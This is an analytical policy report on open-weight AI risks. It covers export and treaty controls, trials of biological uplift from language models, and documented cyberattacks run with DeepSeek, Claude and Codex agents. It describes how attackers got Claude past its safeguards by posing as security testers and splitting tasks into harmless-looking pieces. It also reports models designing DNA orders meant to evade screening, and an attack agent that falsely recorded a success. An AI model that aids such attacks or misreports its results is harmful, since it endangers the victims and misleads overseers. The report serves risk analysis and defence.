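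Old models lose users as better ones appear. In Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the person who uploaded another copy describes the model as "several major generational upgrades behind". Old files can also stop working when the software around them changes, but volunteers have prevented that here. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which accompanies a further copy, gives instructions for running it in current programs. Ageing is weak protection against misuse because someone who already gets the harmful result they want has no need to upgrade.

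### Models too large for a home computer

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only about a billion weights and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Today's open-weight language models vary widely in size. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some fit on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-weight class, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*.

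The table shows how many 80-gigabyte H100 chips are needed just to hold each model. Running a model takes some extra memory. Storing each weight in half a byte saves space but can make a model slightly less capable.

| Model | Weights | H100s at one byte per weight | H100s at half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 1 billion | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 2 | 1 |
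| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 10 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 38 | 19 |

Even in the smaller format, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A user could keep part of the model in cheaper, slower memory, but the model would then generate text much more slowly, which is a serious drawback in hacking tasks that take many hours.

Most people who wanted to run such a model would have to rent the chips. The rent would not be a barrier, since 19 H100s cost about $38 an hour at the price used earlier, but a cloud company would have to accept them as customers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on dangerous open-weight models is therefore enforceable, because attackers would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned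 by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these.

MacCarthy also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, a 2-gigabyte copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes under three minutes to download, and the full version of GLM-5.2 takes about 34 hours. The longer download is inconvenient but would not stop a determined attacker, who could also get the files through a file-sharing network instead of a website. MacCarthy's argument is therefore much stronger for running large models than for downloading them.

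Cloud companies would still have to recognise a banned model, and they don't normally examine what their customers run. They could compare customers' files with a digital fingerprint of the original, but retraining the model, or just converting it to another format, changes the fingerprint. Casper and colleagues list how to better trace altered models as one of the field's unsolved technical problems.

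MacCarthy accepts that servers outside American jurisdiction are the main difficulty, and hopes that the United States and China will cooperate. Even if they did, control through large servers would weaken as smaller models caught up.

### Export law and published weights

Export laws, which governments use to stop dangerous technology from crossing borders, generally do not apply to information that is already public. More than 40 countries coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, technical data under the arrangement could conceivably include a fully trained model, but information "in the public domain" is generally exempt.

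American export rules have a similar exemption for published material. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the controls did not cover published weights, so many open-weight models would be exempt, depending on their licences. A company might therefore have needed permission to send weights privately to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide. That May the department announced that it was scrapping the controls, but the older exemption for published material did not depend on them.

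The United States could try to require companies to get permission before publishing weights, but the First Amendment might prevent this. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that weights are probably not protected speech. They also say that restricting open releases would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

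Enforcement would be difficult too. Export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Controls on open models are likewise likely to be porous, according to an article in Just Security, which favors deciding how to release each model based on the risks it poses instead.

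Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is less pessimistic, arguing that export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint is something that attackers need and a government can withhold. Weights still on a company's servers meet that test, which is why the June 2026 order could cut off Anthropic's models within hours. Advanced chips and large cloud servers meet it for the biggest models, but a government cannot withhold a small model file that thousands of people have already saved.

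### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating or mutating malicious code, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). It would also restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities, allowing them only if companies met certain conditions.

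The commerce ministry said attackers could use these technologies against critical infrastructure. However, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. GLM-5.3 would seem to be exempt because Z.ai had published its weights in August.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the draft's separate tests for large models, which include training with 10²⁶ FLOP, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking in the global top ten in certain assessments. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took only about a tenth of that computation, but a high ranking could still bring such a model under the rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro would meet the size threshold. The controls would not cover lightweight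 models that run on customers' own devices, even though these are the hardest to recall. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through the developers' servers, which would not count as an export.

How much the draft would reduce misuse depends largely on whether publishing a new model's weights would count as an export. If it would, China could stop its companies from releasing their strongest models, which would make a big difference because, as Hedlin notes, most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If it would not, a company could publish a model and then rely on the exemption for public technology.

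*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher who calls the AI entries in the draft controls a new measure against proliferation. But the draft is also meant to protect Chinese secrets and industry. One provision would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data.

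China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called in July for both open-source development and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November, and Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights before that date.

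### American reviews before release

Open-weight models appear to be excluded from the voluntary White House reviews. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks they won too broad an exemption.

MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which MacCarthy says should have to pass equally rigorous testing. An open-weight model should be reviewed even though users can remove its safeguards, because the review may be the last chance to prevent misuse. The common objection that testing removable safeguards is pointless is a good reason to test what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with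 gpt-oss.

Reviewers who waited for the public announcement would have little time before the weights were published. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Z.ai waited two weeks to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. A government that wanted to retrain a model and measure its most dangerous abilities would probably need access before the announcement, or the power to delay the release.

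## Laboratory trials with novices and the biological weapons route

Since governments cannot recall open-weight models, the danger depends partly on how much those models help someone who wants to do serious harm. Biological weapons worry many researchers most, because a contagious pathogen could kill people far from where an attacker released it. Language models already outscore most virologists on written tests of practical questions about viruses. But the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, found little sign that they helped beginners do laboratory work.

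### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

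The organisers divided the participants at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including videos and forums, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

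The tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The main outcome was how many people completed the middle three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

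So few people finished the main sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. For the main sequence the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6 in 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, that range implies that between about 5 and 16 would succeed with language models. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase but not against a doubling.

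The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they also worked alone, could not study between sessions and had only eight weeks, and a patient group could avoid all three limits.

The trial used closed models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available in the last weeks. The best open-weight models of 2026 are more capable, so the trial doesn't measure how much help a person could get from a downloaded model today.

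### Why models help more on paper

According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which virologists describe practical laboratory problems. In the usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a person or model scores only by picking all the correct ones and no others. Experts answer about 22% correctly.

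In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. They gave 57 people with little biology experience computer-based tasks, some with up to 13 hours allowed. On the virology test, people with language models scored 28% and people with only the internet scored 5%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, the scores were 41% and 10%. Experts without AI scored 31% on the second test, and beginners with models beat them on both.

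Zhang and colleagues report that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks. That figure appears to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies. Average accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a much larger effect than Active Site found with models of the same generation.

Part of the explanation is that the expert who writes a test question has already worked out which details matter. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice that something is wrong, describe it usefully and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Even on written tests, beginners with models often scored lower than the models did alone, because they did not know when to trust the models' answers.

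How much a model helps also depends on what else is available. Test questions tend to require rare knowledge that is hard to find with a search engine, whereas many websites and videos demonstrate basic laboratory methods. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that one task was based on, people with models did no better than people without, although some refusals and a mistake in the instructions make that result less reliable.

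Laboratory work involves many steps, and a mistake in any one can ruin the project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 85%, the chance of finishing rises to about 20%. Most beginners would therefore fail at a long project even when each step is fairly easy, but slightly better advice at every step could nearly double the number who finish.

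### Wrong advice and the models of 2026

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the models' frequent errors were a cause of the result. Many people had taken the result to mean that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a thing rather than reading about it. If so, better models would not help much.

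A joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND looked at the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original trial had recorded 56 people with access to models as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

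If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at that same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills, and it covers only one of the three main tasks. But it suggests that the models' advice was part of the barrier, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

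Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those newer models. The 2026 evidence is mixed and comes mostly from written plans.

Amazon ran the largest of these studies, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 527 people without expert knowledge to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either the internet or an unreleased frontier model. The 139 participants in biology had all taken at least one relevant university-level course. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

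The model produced no material uplift in biology. It produced material uplift only for radiological weapons, which Amazon says it fixed before release. Under the study's strict definition, uplift was material only if the model improved some part of the plans by at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people started from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. Still, specialists put the average chance that a biological plan written with the model would end in mass casualties as low as 2.6%.

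In a smaller trial of open-weight models, Reflection gave ten people access to its model Beam and ten others access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 before releasing Beam in November 2026. None had a scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus from a past pandemic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

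The trial cannot support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because no group used only the internet. It suggests that most people with no scientific background would make no progress in an afternoon, but that an occasional person might get much further. That possibility matters for policy because an attack needs only one capable attacker.

| Trial | People | Models | Work | Result |
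|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Closed, mid-2025 | Laboratory tasks, 8 weeks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mostly closed, 2025 | Computer-based questions | Accuracy over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology | Closed, unreleased | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Open-weight, 2026 | Written plan, 5 hours | 17 scored zero; no comparison without AI |

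Written expertise, at least, is now available to anyone who can run a large open-weight model. Reflection tested 13 such models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, on a recent version of the human pathogens test. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, well above the experts' 31%. In a separate test, only three refused more than 36% of the high-risk biology requests, and users can remove those three models' refusals.

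### People who already have some training

Most trials recruit novices because there are so many of them, but people with some training may gain more from the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that trained people can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. When experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a closed model, in September 2026, Anthropic saw that people who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, such as quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten.

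Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known biological or chemical weapon, though it calls this a cautious assumption, not a finding. It also judges that the model cannot yet replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, because the model has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

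When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it was more worried about trained groups than about individuals. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic based this claim on tests with experts and written plans, not laboratory work, and an AI company has reasons both to play down such risks and to advertise its model's abilities. But the claim is the clearest warning so far about what the best closed models could do if somebody stole or published their weights.

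### Evo 2 and other specialised models

Some biological models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with open weights in 2025. According to *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026), it was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. Researchers then used it to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but cannot infect people, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory.

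Evo 2's makers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, including all human viruses, as a precaution, and the model performed poorly on them as a result. But James Black and colleagues later fine-tuned it on some data of the excluded kind and recovered part of the ability. They tested this only on a computer, and predicting something about a virus is a long way from making one. Even so, leaving out data offers limited protection when anyone can find it in public scientific databases.

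A training cap might not cover such models. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and treats each DNA letter as a token, so the formula used earlier gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about twice the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty but less than a quarter of a looser cap of 10²⁵. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters took about 10²³ FLOP, and many protein design tools took less. Under MIRI's draft, developers could train models of that size with approval, and might get an exemption for medical research even above the limit. Limits on computation are designed to stop AI systems with very general abilities and are a poor way to find the few narrow models that could be dangerous. To find those, regulators would do better to examine a model's training data and abilities.

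Specialised models have mostly been useful to experts, who know which design to ask for and how to test it. That is changing because general language models can now operate some of these tools for their users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that this makes the tools usable by more people and lets experts try far more designs. Under a freeze, existing language models could keep operating these tools, including new specialised models that fell below the cap.

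### Skill, materials and equipment

A model's advice is of little use without suitable materials, a place to work and people with the necessary skills. A freeze would leave these barriers in place, and history suggests that they are substantial.

In the early 1990s the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried for several years to make biological weapons. It had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but its several releases of biological material caused no known illness. In one attack in Tokyo in 1993, it released a harmless strain of bacteria that vets use in vaccines. The group did far more damage with nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground.

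Aum's failures show that money and degrees are not enough to make biological weapons, but they don't prove that such weapons are too hard for terrorists, as is often claimed. Some of the failures came from mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have noticed, and language models do well on written tests of troubleshooting. A similar group today could seek that advice from a model on its own computers, without telling any outsider. Aum is therefore more useful as an example of the kind of group that existing models might help than as evidence that they would help nobody.

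Scientists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells, a skill that people were thought to learn from a teacher. But very few completed the whole sequence, and even they had a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had paid for.

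### Checking orders for DNA

Few people can make long stretches of DNA themselves, so most researchers order it from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening is useful because it works regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

The law on DNA screening is weak. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen their orders, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise it. More than a year later, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, was still describing gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Careful screening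 costs a company money that a careless competitor saves, which is a good argument for making screening compulsory everywhere.

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins, and screening software failed to recognise many of the new versions. After its developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

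Language models have now been tested on similar tasks. In Reflection's tests, the best of the 13 open-weight models averaged 46% on designing DNA orders that would get past screening and still be usable. The tests had only ten examples, other AI models did the grading, and nobody ordered any DNA. On a related test, Claude Mythos 5.1 met every requirement for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to stop using that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. These results are a reason to improve screening software, but they do not show that a model could reliably defeat a real company's checks.

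### What a freeze would change

The table separates the kinds of help that a model might give. It assumes a training cap that everyone obeys.

| Kind of help | Available now | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on known pathogens | Yes, from open-weight models | None |
| Practical help for a novice | A little in 2025; untested with 2026 models | Limits further improvement |
| Help for a trained, well-funded group | Probably, from the best closed models without safeguards | Depends on who can get the weights |
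| Replacing a leading specialist in developing a new weapon | Not yet, in Anthropic's judgement | Prevents or delays it |

The best argument for a freeze is that a model able to replace the rarest experts might help a group make something worse than known pathogens. Known pathogens are dangerous, but doctors have studied them, and some have vaccines or treatments. No model seems able to replace those experts yet. Post-training could improve existing models, but improving them at biology would probably be harder than it was for hacking, because a biological experiment can take weeks and requires real materials.

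For a trained group, what happens to the closed models matters more than the cap itself. Gounder describes five cases in which Anthropic found users doing worrying biological research and blocked it, which would not have been possible with an open-weight model. Only the extended cap would restrict both the release of closed models' weights and open-weight developers' efforts to match those models.

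Novices are the hardest group to assess. A freeze now would come too late to preserve the conditions tested in the Active Site trial. Repeating the trial with 2026 open-weight models would show how much uplift would remain under a freeze. Danger would not rise in proportion to uplift, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

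The physical barriers would also change during a freeze. Equipment and DNA will probably keep getting cheaper, and automated laboratories may replace some of the skills that beginners lack. But governments would have time to make screening compulsory, and developers of screening software would have fewer new design tools to keep up with. If governments did not use that time, the same open-weight models could become more dangerous because the laboratory work had become easier.

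## Intrusions carried out with DeepSeek

Recorded attacks show how attackers use models, while tests measure what a model could do for them. In 2026 investigators described several campaigns involving DeepSeek models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs the models on its own servers for customers. It can cut off an attacker who uses those servers, but not one who runs a downloaded copy.

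### A hacker with more than 460 targets

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had attacked more than 460 systems. The hacker used the messaging app Telegram to send instructions to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model, in this case one from DeepSeek, run commands on a computer.

In one logged session in May, the model chose a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded a published exploit and found 84 copies of Langflow on the internet. The attack failed because the exploit needed a setting that the vulnerable target did not have. The model then compared ten kinds of software and picked n8n, a program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 copies of n8n in China, checked roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The n8n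 exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the model found none on those three systems or on more than 50 others.

Every attack that the model attempted by itself failed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 servers that used Marimo, a data-analysis program. These 14 systems are about 3% of the known targets, but the hacker had deleted a list of other targets, so there may have been more victims.

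Unit 42 says the automated attacks came close to working. That is reasonable, because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. It also says the model did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That seems exaggerated, because the model checked the versions of about 40 systems in that session, which ordinary scanning software can also do quickly.

A closed model may have helped with the successful attacks. The hacker had given OpenAI's coding tool Codex access to folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 noticed a link between those folders and the attacks that worked. Unit 42 found no record of the hacker's conversations with Codex, so it could not confirm what the tool did.

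Unit 42 learned all this because the agent made a mistake. When the hacker asked for a file server, the agent exposed the whole home folder to the internet, including target lists, access keys and its own logs. The settings pointed to DeepSeek's servers, so the hacker was using the hosted service.

### Campaigns that did more damage

Other attackers had more success. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 2,431 files on an unprotected server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes break-ins at a Thai government system, an Afghan government application and two Taiwanese companies. DeepSeek V4-Pro found ways past defences and wrote attack scripts. It ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model carry out long tasks. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so Anthropic's own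 models may not have been involved.

Much of the campaign was conventional. In Thailand, for example, the attackers used SQLMap, a free tool that breaks into databases through badly written websites. One of the Taiwanese companies had left access keys in files that anyone could read. Hunt.io does not report how often the model's attempts failed or whether the attackers ran DeepSeek themselves.

Hunt.io described a separate campaign in September, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The attackers had built a system that divided each attack into tasks for agents running on Claude, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. They broke into a government office system in Beijing's Fengtai district and copied 822 account records and some health documents. They also gained full access to a university's campus-card database.

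The agents organised the work, but the break-ins relied on ordinary scripts, published exploits and leaked passwords. The attackers tried to exploit eight catalogued flaws, dating from 2014 to 2024. One agent falsely recorded that an attack had worked, and others kept building on that claim although more than 27 follow-up tests failed. One setting in the system pointed to DeepSeek's own service, but others pointed to private relays, which could have passed requests to a hosted model or to a copy on the attackers' own machines.

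AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the widest campaign, in which a Russian-speaking attacker with low to medium skill got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in mainly through weak passwords and exploited no software flaws to do so. At least two commercial AI services helped the attacker write tools and plan attacks, and CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* names DeepSeek and Claude among the models. The attacker then stole complete password databases from several organisations, but could not adapt when a plan failed and gave up on well-protected targets.

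NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, reports the broadest claim, which comes from the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. The firm says Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. It had obtained some of the groups' scripts and logs. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

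| Investigator | How attackers reached DeepSeek | Results | How investigators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | DeepSeek's own service | No successes by the model alone; 14 systems breached by hand | Files the agent exposed |
| Hunt.io, July | Not stated | Break-ins at two government systems and two companies | Files on an open server |
| Hunt.io, September | DeepSeek's own service and private relays | Break-ins at a government office, an education platform and a university | Files on five open servers |
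| AWS | A commercial service | More than 600 firewalls breached | Files on an open server |
| TeamT5 | Not stated | Attacks more than doubled; no totals given | Scripts and logs |

### What a regulator could cut off

None of these investigators established that attackers had run downloaded DeepSeek weights on their own machines. In the cases where the means of access is known, the attackers used a hosted service at least partly. Bloomberg's article describes the attacks as misuse of open-source AI. The models are open-source, but the attackers may not have downloaded them.

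DeepSeek could therefore have stopped some of this activity by closing accounts, and the Chinese government could require it to look for such misuse. In the case that Unit 42 investigated, OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account that it believes was linked to the hacker. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models. A model on a company's servers can be just as useful to attackers as a downloaded one if the company does little to stop them.

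China would be a party to MIRI's draft treaty, so a freeze under such a treaty could come with common rules for monitoring hosted models. But a customer that DeepSeek banned could go to another company that hosts the same model, or rent chips and run it privately.

Attackers can also use other people's copies of open-weight models. Many people run these models with Ollama, a free program that requires no password by default, and some leave it open to the internet. In June 2026 the security firm Sysdig observed an attacker running a hacking tool on such a server without needing an account or receiving a bill. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) reports that three operators did much the same between March and May, on servers that researchers had set up as decoys. Closing these servers would depend on thousands of owners fixing their settings rather than on one company enforcing its rules.

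### The Claude campaign of September 2025

Account bans helped stop a campaign that ran on a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

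The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it obtained.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. But the attackers had to check Claude's output because it sometimes included invented findings or passwords that did not work.

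The long run of requests eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations. By then the group had probably given other teams some of its access to those organisations, and banning it from Claude could not revoke that access. The group could also have moved to another company's model without Anthropic knowing.

Developers of closed models could keep improving their monitoring during a freeze, but attackers would keep trying to evade it. TeamT5 found that another group had since used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, again by posing as a security tester.

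### Attacks that investigators do not see

The public record contains far more evidence about closed models because their developers can search users' requests for signs of misuse. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on data from Google's Gemini model. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* points out that models people run themselves lack such central monitoring. For those models, investigators have to rely on traces left on the victim's systems or on the attacker's mistakes. Unit 42, Hunt.io and Amazon learned the details of their cases from files that attackers left exposed, and a more careful attacker might have left nothing to find.

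Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 100 run open-weight models privately. If developers catch 40 of the first group and investigators happen to find four of the second, misuse of closed models will look ten times as common in published cases.

Even a thorough investigation of the victim's computers may not reveal which model the attackers used. Lee describes a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems, got into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream investigated the attack but could not identify the model.

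Developers also miss cases. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that OpenAnalysis, an outside group, recovered records showing that Claude had done most of the work in break-ins at 14 or more companies.

The lack of confirmed attacks with privately run DeepSeek models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. They may still be less common than misuse of hosted models, because an account is easier to set up than a large model and attackers have little need to hide from a company that seldom stops them. Stricter monitoring of hosted models could stop some attackers and push others onto private machines, and reported cases might then fall by more than actual attacks.

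### Whether AI explains the rise in attacks

TeamT5's figure does not show that AI caused attacks to double. The Bloomberg article gives no totals, no starting date and no definition of an attack. Chinese hacking had also grown quickly before DeepSeek's models were widely used. In January 2025, Taiwan was already reporting that Chinese attacks had doubled, according to *Cyber menu 2025* from RIA, an Estonian state authority. CyberMaterial (2025) reports that Chinese hacking more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, which American officials and experts attributed to private companies that break into systems and sell the access to several government customers.

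Other counts have risen much more slowly. Lee cites official figures that attempted intrusions into Taiwan's government networks rose about 10%, from 2.4 million a day in 2024 to 2.63 million in 2025. NSFOCUS's *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) counts 308 incidents involving advanced hacking groups around the world in 2025, only 4% more than the year before. The company saw clear signs of AI use in 11 of the 72 active groups it followed.

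TeamT5's count may include 2026 and covers only certain groups, so these figures do not refute it. The two counts also measure different things, since one automated scan can produce thousands of attempted intrusions, while a single incident may involve months of work. Large scans do not need AI agents. Lee describes a Chinese contractor that built an automated scanning platform and had been operating since 2018.

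A fairer test would compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not, over the same months and with the same definition of an attack. AI could make this comparison harder too. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, which makes it harder to recognise that attacks come from the same group. AI has probably contributed to the increase, since in the recovered logs models do work that hackers would otherwise have done themselves, but nobody has published figures on how much it contributed.

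### What attackers can do without a frontier model

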